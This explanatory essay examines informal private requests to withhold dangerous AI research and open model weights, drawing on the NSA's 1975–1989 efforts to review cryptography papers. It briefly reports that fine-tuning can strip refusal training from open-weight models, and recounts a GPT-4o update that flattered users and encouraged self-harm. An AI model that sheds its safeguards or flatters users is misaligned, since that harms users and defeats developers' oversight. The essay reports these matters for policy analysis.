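# Private persuasion as a way to stop the release of dangerous AI research

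## What is informal private persuasion, and what can it stop?

Informal private persuasion is the practice of privately asking researchers or companies to hold back work that the person asking thinks is dangerous. In each private request, someone who is legally free to publish is asked to withhold, delay or change a release. Peer outreach is a private request made by fellow researchers or developers rather than by a government. Governments also make private requests. From 1981, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, invited cryptographers to show it their papers before publication, and they could ignore its advice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption.

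In a hypothetical case, a team of five has trained a capable AI model and plans to post its weights on a public website on Friday. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter it. On Tuesday, a researcher at another laboratory who used to work with two of the five hears about the plan. She has tested a similar model and found that it gave competent help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. She writes to ask her old colleagues not to post the weights.

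### Requests, conditions and orders

The simplest test of a private request is whether the team can ignore it and face nothing worse than some awkwardness at the next conference. Most related ways to hold back research fail this test, because ignoring them has more serious consequences.

A public open letter is the method most like private persuasion, since it also leaves the developer free to refuse. But customers, journalists and possible recruits read an open letter, so refusing damages the developer's reputation. Everyone who reads it also learns that the model exists and that somebody thinks it is dangerous. A private letter avoids that publicity, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the reason given was good.

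Journals can refuse to publish a paper, and funders can attach conditions to a grant. Under *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a policy of the publisher Springer, editors decline a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit, though the publisher expects this to happen "only very rarely". The author can still submit the paper elsewhere, so funders have more leverage. Under its July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, the United States Government (2026) can limit information sharing as a condition of a grant. Scientists who fail to recognise and report research in the prohibited category can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions that take no federal money to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility later.

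The colleague has no contract to enforce, such as a non-disclosure agreement. A contract binds people because they signed it, and the other side can sue if they break it.

A licence requirement forbids an act until the government permits it, which no private request can do. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's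 Claude Fable 5*). An earlier licence rule, from January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but left out open-weight models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*), so the invented team would not have needed a licence under it.

The strictest instrument is the secrecy order, which applies only to inventions in patent applications. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, once a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can renew it. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. Anyone who knowingly publishes despite an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and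 two years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, 356 of them new that year. Two of the new orders came from the NSA. The Commissioner cannot use a secrecy order to stop a team from publishing if it never files a patent application.

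These distinctions are harder to draw when the person asking has power over the person asked. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's AI framework, which was unpublished when Conner wrote in October, a de facto licensing system. Yet a month earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that an explicit power to block unsafe models was still only a proposal among Senate negotiators. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) also treats it as an open question whether the US constitution protects model weights as speech. A government that is unsure what it can lawfully order has a reason to ask instead. A company that receives such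 a request has to guess what would happen if it refused, and the less it can rule out a penalty, the closer the request is to an order.

### Why weights differ from a paper

The leading American companies have mostly kept their models' weights on their own servers and sold access over the internet. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this step "one-directional", meaning that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

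Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. It could stop offering that file, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month.

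Nobody can recall a published paper either, but a paper gives its reader less than downloaded weights do. A reader who learns how a team trained a model must still gather the data, pay for the computers and get the training to work, whereas anyone who downloads the weights starts with the finished product. Tse and colleagues rightly count the computing power, money and time this saves among the benefits of openness, but criminals save as much as start-ups do. The researchers also note that running and adapting the very largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

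The downloader can also remove the developer's precautions. Filters that sit outside the model and block harmful requests are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are somewhat harder to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples) can undo them. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such defences. Most people will never try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive, and is concerned instead about highly motivated attackers. But it takes only one attacker to strip a model of its precautions and post the result for everyone else.

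### Making codes and breaking them

The main historical case concerns papers in cryptography, a field where the idea itself can be most of what a researcher produces. In the narrow sense, cryptography is the study of how to make codes, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break them. Much of the encryption that protects messages, payments and government secrets relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the product is large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the two primes in any useful time. *美 NSA, AI 기업에 "암호 해독 연구 일시 중단" 요청* (정, 2026) explains that a new method for such a problem could expose encrypted data or let someone forge digital signatures.

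An agency like the NSA can therefore object to both kinds of paper. A stronger code in an open journal may protect foreign messages that the agency wants to read, and a stronger attack may expose the messages of its own government and its country's banks. Researchers need the attacks in order to trust the codes, because the best evidence that a code is sound is that capable people have long tried and failed to break it. If an author agrees to withhold an attack, the public may keep relying on a code that a foreign service has already broken.

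### Five steps a request must survive

The letter will keep the team's weights off the internet only if five steps succeed. The colleague must learn of the release in time, reach whoever decides, give a convincing reason, and get an agreement, and the agreement must then last while others catch up. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier steps had succeeded (a made-up figure), the request would work about one time in three.

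Whether someone learns of a planned release in time to stop it is mostly luck. The team doesn't have to tell anyone, and posting a file takes little time. If the colleague had heard on Saturday, even a perfect argument would have achieved almost nothing, because the first copies would already have been on other people's machines. The NSA was in a much better position in 2026 because, according to VandeHei, the companies themselves told it about their progress.

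She may then write to the wrong person. Her two friends might be engineers with no say over the release, while the decision belongs to a founder or an investor she has never met. With open-weight models, the right person is even harder to find. Casper and colleagues describe supply chains in which one group trains a model and others modify and redistribute it, often in different countries. There may be no single person who can stop the release.

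It is hard for her to give the team a convincing reason. Describing the dangerous procedure in full would spread it, but a vague warning would sound like one from any other worried correspondent. The team can also reasonably reply that comparable models are already out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical biological know-how, and that open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. So she has to show what this release would add to what people can already download, which is much harder than showing that the model is dangerous.

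Timing is also a problem for her. In a 2023 exchange under the forum post *Public Weights?*, one participant doubted that anyone could convince developers to hide their weights yet, but thought it might become possible once the technology was dangerous enough. Jeff Kaufman replied that there was "no going back" after publication, and hoped that developers would withhold the next round of models, or at least test them thoroughly before release. Both points seem right, which is a problem because the best evidence of danger may arrive only after somebody has released the model.

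Even if the team believes her, it may still post. The five have promised the model to collaborators, they want the credit, and a rival may publish first. Only they would lose by holding back, and the benefit would go to strangers. An inventor under a secrecy order can claim compensation, but the colleague has nothing to offer the team except perhaps her help. The team may also answer that it will "think carefully about timing", which she mistakes for agreement.

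Even a sincere agreement may not last. One of the five might leave with a copy, a new investor might want publicity, or a thief might get in. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared in 2026 that China might steal the AI companies' code-breaking work. A team that keeps its promise and protects its files still controls only its own model. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, before developers of would-be copies received requests of their own, and said that some researchers could reproduce the work. Its stated aim, quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, was to limit the initial number of organisations that might do so and give the field more time for discussion. How much time this provides depends on how far behind other developers are. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed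 frontier by six to twelve months, which is a rough guide rather than a current measurement.

### Preventing, delaying and changing a release

When people say that a request "worked", they may mean that it kept a dangerous result or model from ever becoming public, delayed its release, or led the developer to release a changed version.

Prevention is the hardest to establish because it depends on what people who never received the letter do. Suppose the team shelves its model for good, and seven months after that Friday an unconnected group posts one just as capable. The five kept their promise, so the request prevented their release, but it only delayed public access, because anyone, including people who meant harm, could download an equivalent model seven months later. Public access matters more for safety than the team's conduct, and judging how the request affected it requires an estimate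 of when an equivalent would have appeared without the request.

The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. In computer security, researchers who find a serious flaw generally tell the software's maker before the public, so that engineers can repair it first. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes this custom, known as responsible disclosure, as a possible model for other areas of computer science. It suits broken encryption methods fairly well, since users can switch to new ones, though slowly. It suits model weights less well because nobody can patch a copy on a stranger's computer, so the time has to go into building defences outside the model or watching how people use a weaker version. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-2, under a policy it called "staged release". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares the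 debate that followed with the older one over software flaws.

Changing a release is often the easiest thing to ask of an author. According to Science Editor's report on how journals handle risky biology, an editor can publish a paper as is, remove the harmful details, add a commentary, or reject it. A model's weights, unlike a paper, contain no passages that can be deleted. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training itself, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it was too late to ask for it when the colleague wrote three days before release.

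She could still ask the team to limit the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach, in which developers give whatever access they can provide safely and defer the rest. The team might post a weaker model on Friday, or let people use the full one through a website while keeping the weights on its own machines. If her fears then prove right, the team can take the hosted model down, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

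## Why did the NSA ask cryptographers to submit papers voluntarily?

The NSA asked cryptographers to submit papers voluntarily because it could not force them to. Between 1975 and 1980, its officials claimed authority over research grants, one of its employees warned authors about arms-export law, and the agency obtained secrecy orders on two inventions. None of these actions gave it control over ordinary academic papers, and universities and the press protested the attempts that became public. In 1981, the agency settled for inviting authors to show it their manuscripts.

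The NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States until about 1970, according to an NSA lecturer's internal talks from July 1981, which have since been declassified. After that, American companies began to sell encryption machines, and banks began to worry about computer fraud. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people might communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA accepted that the pair had worked without access to secret material but still regarded their technique as classified.

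### Claims over research grants

Fred Weingarten ran a computer research programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. In June 1975 one of his grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told him that by law only the NSA could fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Within a week the NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. The House Committee on Government Operations printed this correspondence in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop all NSF grants for cryptology. The memos support a weaker claim, since the warning came from a grantee who worked with both agencies.

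NSA officials Cecil Corry and David Boak made a similar claim themselves when they visited Weingarten on 20 April 1977. They suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. Weingarten answered that his lawyers had found no directive covering research, and Corry and Boak remarked that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them cryptography proposals for technical review, but he would not accept a secret review, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

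Corry then wrote to thank the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. John Pasta, the head of Weingarten's division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this. In November he told Corry that the NSF would put any NSA comments in the applicant's file and give the applicant an unsigned copy on request.

Two congressional committees reached different conclusions about these dealings. In April 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants, although some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular ones. The House Committee on Government Operations found a tendency "to advance exaggerated claims of authority", but did not try to settle whether this was policy or the work of individuals. The letters support the House committee's finding better, since Corry claimed an agreement that the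 NSF had expressly declined to make.

Reviewing proposals was also a poor way to spot dangerous work. The NSA approved an NSF grant application from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that now protects most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

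### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 a man who signed himself J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. Hellman's group was due to present new work at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer argued that the society and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons from the United States. The regulations covered cipher machines and technical data about them, and Meyer took them to mean that publishing an article in a journal with foreign subscribers was an export. He named no authors but listed the issues in which Hellman's articles had appeared.

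Meyer gave only his home address. Reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman had already asked the NSA's staff which areas of research he should avoid, but they would not tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz thought he could. He warned Hellman, however, that the university would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs, and a long court case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families.

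On 10 October Hellman presented the papers while Merkle and Pohlig stood silently beside him. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he recalls asking the audience to treat his words as if they came from the students. The government took no action against anyone.

The Senate committee investigated and found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, as a member of the IEEE, and that no NSA official had prompted him. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a naval intelligence officer who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter, cited that finding whenever the subject came up. Nothing in the published record contradicts it. But Hellman and his students had to decide what to do before anyone had investigated, when it was hard for them to tell whether an NSA employee's warning of prosecution came from the agency itself. The warning changed who presented the work, but the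 results became public anyway.

### Two secrecy orders

Unlike Meyer's letter, a secrecy order had legal force, though only over patent applications. The NSA obtained two at almost the same time in the spring of 1978.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida, one of his students and the foundation received an order to tell nobody about it except federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason, set no time limit and did not explain how to appeal.

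Davida could hardly have complied with the order. He told Congress that he first heard of it in a telephone call, while several students waited in his office and listened. He had already described some of the work in an NSF proposal and in a technical report that the department's secretary might have sent to anyone who asked. The order required him to list the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked anything. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested, and newspapers across the country ran the story. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice rescinding the order.

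The other order covered a voice scrambler, which would let people talk by telephone or radio without being overheard. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had designed it in Seattle and planned to sell it cheaply. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. The inventors received their patent in February 1980.

Inman called Davida's order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, who had tried to suppress material that was already public, and he set up a board of senior staff to approve any future order. The House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the board but did not accept the excuse, because the law makes the head of the agency responsible. Inman had approved the Seattle order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should err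 on the side of national security when in doubt. He also complained that the inventors' publicists were now using the order to advertise the scrambler, arguing that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying.

Inman said that if Davida had chosen to publish in an academic journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". He meant that Davida had sought a profit and could not complain about academic freedom. But his argument also showed how little the law could do for him, because a researcher who wanted to avoid the NSA could conclude that it was safest to publish quickly and not apply for a patent.

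### What Inman feared

Inman asked an internal panel how the agency might control the publication of cryptography. As Corrigan-Gibbs recounts from the declassified history, the panel offered three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and academics to comply voluntarily. The panel thought the damage was already too serious for the agency to do nothing.

He turned to persuasion after failing to get a law. The law would have been modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The internal history describes the proposed bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and President Carter's administration was wary of anything that might affect individual rights or academic freedom.

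Inman went to California to meet researchers and business leaders, and in 1978 his office telephoned Hellman to arrange a meeting. That October he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 he set out the agency's case in a public speech. He said that, as far as he knew, no law limited the publication of private cryptographic research within the United States. But Pierce reports that in 1980 the agency held that the arms regulations did authorise it to restrain such papers.

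Inman feared that foreign governments whose messages the NSA could read might change their codes after an article exposed a weakness, or adopt a stronger method described in a journal. He also feared that academics might independently discover and publish the principles behind American codes, which would help foreign services attack them.

The age of the equipment made both losses worse. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the NSA was then working on codes and machines meant to remain useful through 2030, while some of the encoding equipment still in service dated from soon after the Second World War. The agency kept old machines in use by modifying them gradually. If researchers published the theory behind newer designs, small modifications would no longer be enough and the agency would have to retire the older machines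 much sooner. The government therefore had good reason to want even a few years' delay.

These seem to have been the agency's real reasons, because the NSA lecturer gave the same two to colleagues in 1981, in a text marked confidential. The main worry was that first-class American mathematicians would educate the countries whose messages the agency read. The lecturer thought it possible, but less likely, that the mathematicians would publish a way to break American codes.

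Outsiders could not check the NSA's case, which weakened it. Inman told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that there were documented instances in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information, and that the House's intelligence committee had seen them, but he could not describe them. He also conceded that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government. His staff worried about how far the same bright people might get in ten years. The NSA lecturer was franker, admitting that officials could assert "irreparable harm where little or none exists" and giving past secrecy orders on trivial devices as the example.

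Hellman argued that holding back research on codes also carried a risk, because businesses and private citizens were coming to depend on computers and weak commercial codes would themselves threaten national security. Wallerstein similarly argues that foreign agents might manipulate financial data. Inman accepted part of this argument in his 1979 speech, saying that stopping private work on codes would be a disservice to everyone. Decades later he told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, and that the harm to intelligence had been less dramatic than he had feared.

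### The Adleman and Rivest grants

By 1980 the NSA was also willing to pay for research. The NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, had suggested two years earlier that the agency run a small programme of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2–3 million. Inman found the idea "most attractive". In July and August 1980 he wrote to the NSF about proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the three inventors of RSA.

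On 14 August an NSF official, Bruce Barnes, phoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes called it an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned and said that the NSA wanted to fund the work. Adleman did not want the NSA's money. He said he had applied to the NSF, and he wondered what would happen if the NSA decided to classify his results and he refused.

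Inman told *Science* that the agency simply wanted to support the research itself. According to Wallerstein, however, Inman told the NSF in letters that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The two explanations are compatible, but the second makes Adleman's suspicion look reasonable, because whoever pays for research can attach conditions to it.

The NSF itself approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980, with a new clause in the award letter. The clause required Adleman to tell the foundation at once about any results that might need to be classified. Before publishing such results, he had to let the NSF review them and then wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the work, he had to help it secure all the related notes and papers.

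When Rivest's turn came, MIT objected that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981. MIT was therefore willing to show the NSA its results, as long as its researchers did not have to wait for permission to publish. The NSA could get most of what it wanted from the clause, and avoid the dispute, by inviting researchers to submit their papers.

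The NSA lecturer had similarly concluded that the government's "leverage" was "rather limited". Federal money paid for most of the serious academic work on codes, but the officials who handed it out largely came from universities and sympathised with academics. In the long run, the agency would depend less on laws or money than on the good will of influential academics.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

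The talks meant to win that good will had begun before the dispute over grants. In May 1979 the American Council on Education, which represents universities and colleges, held a meeting in response to Davida's secrecy order and Inman's call for a dialogue. Participants recommended forming a Public Cryptography Study Group, and the NSF agreed to pay for it.

The group first met in Washington on 31 March 1980. Baum, who had been Davida's chancellor at the time of the order, chaired it. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society, and the NSA sent its general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The other six members were Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley, Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors, and one representative each from the IEEE and three societies for computing and mathematics. Cipher Deavours,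 an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

None of the members sought or received a security clearance for the work, so they could not examine the evidence for the danger they were discussing. Daniel Schwartz therefore proposed that they accept provisionally, and on faith, that open work on cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, and then ask what might be done about it. On 29 May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, meaning government control before publication, and to decide later whether they wanted one. The House Committee on Government Operations was uneasy that the members had taken the threat on faith. It also noted that in mid-September they still had no copy of a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether such controls were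 constitutional.

The NSA wanted compulsory rules. According to Pierce, it proposed a law under which the government would either review papers before publication or prosecute their authors afterwards. Both versions would have made it a crime to publish, without a licence, information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security".

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members felt they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They had accepted the danger on faith for the sake of discussion, but they would not restrict other people's publications on that basis. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. Inman had made a similar point to Congress in March, testifying that he did not think controls would work unless the people they covered had agreed to them.

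A draft from the autumn of 1980 was still only "largely" voluntary. Authors would submit papers by choice, but if they and the NSA disagreed, a panel would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to block publication. The final scheme, which the group recommended for a trial period, let the author decide whether to publish.

Under the plan, the NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which areas of research it wanted to see. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, which it would explain "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a panel of five, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the President's science adviser. Authors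 and journals could decline to take part, and authors who did take part could still publish regardless of the panel's advice.

Submitting a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time protected authors from delay, since the journal's referees would be reading it anyway. The NSA disliked the arrangement for that reason. Wallerstein reports that in 1982, after about 46 papers had gone through the process, the agency still feared that a "blockbuster" reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before its reviewers could object. It also worried about the precedent. It had nonetheless accepted the scheme, at least tentatively, and Inman's successor wrote to the American Mathematical Society that April to explain how it would work.

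The phrase "to the extent feasible" meant that an author might have to decide whether to cut a result without knowing why, because a full explanation of the danger might reveal which foreign codes the NSA could break or how American ones worked. In 1977 Weingarten had refused to accept unexplained objections to grants. Authors might well receive such objections under the Study Group's scheme, although they could ignore them.

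### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member who would not accept the proposal. In a minority report he argued against any restraint on research outside the government.

One of his objections was that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to a working system. In March 1980 he had told the House subcommittee that a theoretical procedure in computer science is often very close to an application, and that with cheap microprocessors an engineer could turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine almost overnight. Several areas of pure mathematics also bore directly on codes. A review meant for a small core of dangerous papers could therefore end up covering much of the field.

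He also feared that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that even academics saw a need for controls.

The majority's answer was mostly in the terms of the scheme. The agency had to consult the technical societies about which subjects it covered, people from outside the NSA would choose most of the appeal panel, and the scheme was a trial that any author could decline to join. These terms addressed Davida's fear of compulsion as far as a voluntary scheme could. They did much less to settle the boundary between theory and application, which the societies and the NSA would have to draw themselves. The group also could not promise that the agency would keep relying on requests, because the NSA had not bound itself to the proposal. Pierce, citing the journalist James Bamford, reports that the agency later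 threatened to enforce restrictive laws when researchers did not cooperate.

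## How many cryptographers complied, and did the requests chill research?

Nobody knows what share of cryptographers complied, because the published figures cover the papers the NSA received, not the researchers it asked. Authors had sent the agency about 46 papers by 1982 and more than 500 by 1988, and it asked for changes in a small fraction of them. Some researchers did delay or give up lawful work out of fear, but most of the known cases involve legal threats or grants rather than the voluntary scheme.

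### The figures for 1982

The count of 46 comes from Wallerstein, writing for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. He reports that the NSA judged two of the papers to have implications for national security and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but he does not describe the papers or the settlements. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983), the computer scientist Susan Landau reported that the agency had suggested "minor changes" in two papers, presumably the same ones. In its first year or so, the scheme apparently led two authors to make small edits and stopped nobody from publishing.

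Two objections in 46 papers is a low rate, about 4 percent, but two cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if the 46 papers were a random sample of the field's work, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 15 percent.

Cryptography was then a very small field. Wallerstein describes a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. He does not say when his count of 46 papers began. Those papers make up at least 46 percent of the field's output if the count covers 12 months, and at least 31 percent if it covers 18.

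Those shares assume that every paper the NSA received belonged to the same pool of fewer than 100 a year, but some may not have. Authors sent manuscripts, which a journal might later reject. Companies as well as universities could submit papers, and a number theorist might send a result that nobody would count as cryptography.

Other writers give lower totals for about the same date. Landau puts the number at 35, and *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, puts it at 25, all reviewed "without mishap". These may be running totals from different months. The Technology's Stories article also says the Public Cryptography Study Group had more than 20 members, when it had nine, so its count deserves less weight. Even if only 25 papers reached the agency, they would make up between 17 and 25 percent of the field's output, which is still a sizeable share.

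### Why neither percentage is a compliance rate

The NSA asked authors to send in their papers, and in two cases it asked for changes. It reached agreement both times. The compliance rate for the request to send in papers can't be calculated, because nobody recorded who was asked.

The professional societies passed on the NSA's request but did not follow it up. According to Landau, the American Mathematical Society publicised the request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers but did not ask whether they had. The field had only a few dozen people, so most had presumably heard about the scheme anyway. Authors who sent nothing had probably either decided against submitting or meant to submit and never got round to it.

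Authors also chose which papers to send, so the 4 percent figure may not apply to the rest. In a field producing 100 papers a year, 54 papers would have escaped review over 12 months, or 104 over 18 months. If these were as likely to worry the NSA as the papers it saw, between two and five of them would have contained something it wanted to change. The true number could be lower if conscientious authors made a point of sending their most sensitive results, or higher if authors who expected an objection avoided the NSA.

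Some of the papers would have reached the NSA without a request. MIT, for example, already routinely sent the agency its cryptography results. Wallerstein does not say how many of the 46 papers came from MIT, so it is unclear how many the NSA received only because it asked.

### Later counts

Landau wrote in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* in January 1988 that the NSA had received more than 500 papers. The agency would no longer give exact numbers, and told her only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of them. She also reports that at least once, a researcher did not publish some work because the NSA had asked, but she does not identify the researcher or the subject.

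Total submissions rose from about 46 papers in 1982 to more than 500 at the start of 1988. That is 80 or more a year, roughly double the earlier rate and close to the whole field's yearly output as Wallerstein had described it. Unless many of the papers came from outside the field, either almost every cryptographer was submitting by the mid-1980s or the field had grown considerably. Growth is more likely, because some mathematicians were still refusing to take part in 1989.

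In August of that year, an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received from companies and academics (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If the other 7 percent were typical of the first 500 papers, the NSA would have raised a difficulty with about 35 of them, which is more than "a small number" suggests. But the spokeswoman did not say what period the figure covered or what approval meant, so a paper published after a small change might or might not have counted as approved. The figure also doesn't show that the agency had become stricter, since 7 percent is well within the range that fits the 1982 numbers.

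The agency's records may also have been incomplete. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed a paper by Ralph Merkle, who then worked for the company, and had asked Xerox not to publish it. The spokeswoman said the NSA had no record of a review. Xerox had shown the paper to officials while seeking an export licence for a computer program, so the request may not have come from the office that ran the voluntary scheme. If so, the 93 percent figure leaves out at least one of the most important cases.

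The last count is from August 1989. None of the counts gives the number of authors or separates academic papers from corporate ones, so we can't tell, even from the figure of 500, whether most cryptographers cooperated or a few laboratories sent in everything they wrote.

### Pierce's claim that the scheme failed

Soon after the first counts appeared, Pierce declared in his 1984 article that the voluntary system had failed. He wrote that many researchers thought it infringed academic freedom and disliked the NSA's authority to censor their work. The people the Study Group hoped would take part had "all but officially ignored" it.

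That phrase comes from James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, so it can only describe the scheme's early days, and Pierce gives no count. The phrase is hard to reconcile with 46 papers from a field that published fewer than 100 a year, and even harder to reconcile with the 500 that followed. "Censor" is also too strong a word, because authors could ignore the agency's advice.

Pierce had a better argument, which applied however many people took part. The NSA wanted to review every paper before publication, and a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that. One unreviewed paper might teach a foreign government that its codes were weak. If that paper was among the half that authors did not submit, the NSA gained little from reading the other half. The agency had the same worry about a "blockbuster" result, and Wallerstein reports that it expected the danger to grow as commercial interest drew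 more researchers into the field.

Pierce also compared the scheme with earlier American experiments in voluntary censorship, which had mixed results. During the First World War the government asked reporters to follow rules issued by the State, War and Navy Departments, but publications that had not joined printed the information. In 1954 the Commerce Department tried to persuade businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, and largely failed. But the Office of Censorship, created in 1941, issued a narrow code identifying the types of military information that might help the enemy, and compliance was generally good.

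Cryptographers in 1982 had only a list of research areas to guide them, whereas newspaper editors during the war could check a story against the wartime press code. The NSA could not be more exact without giving away secrets. This vagueness made it harder for authors to censor themselves sensibly and gave the agency a stronger reason to want to see everything.

Pierce argued for a law requiring limited review before publication, partly because the voluntary scheme had failed. He understated how many researchers took part, but he was right that the NSA could not count on seeing a dangerous paper in time.

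### Delayed papers and withdrawn talks

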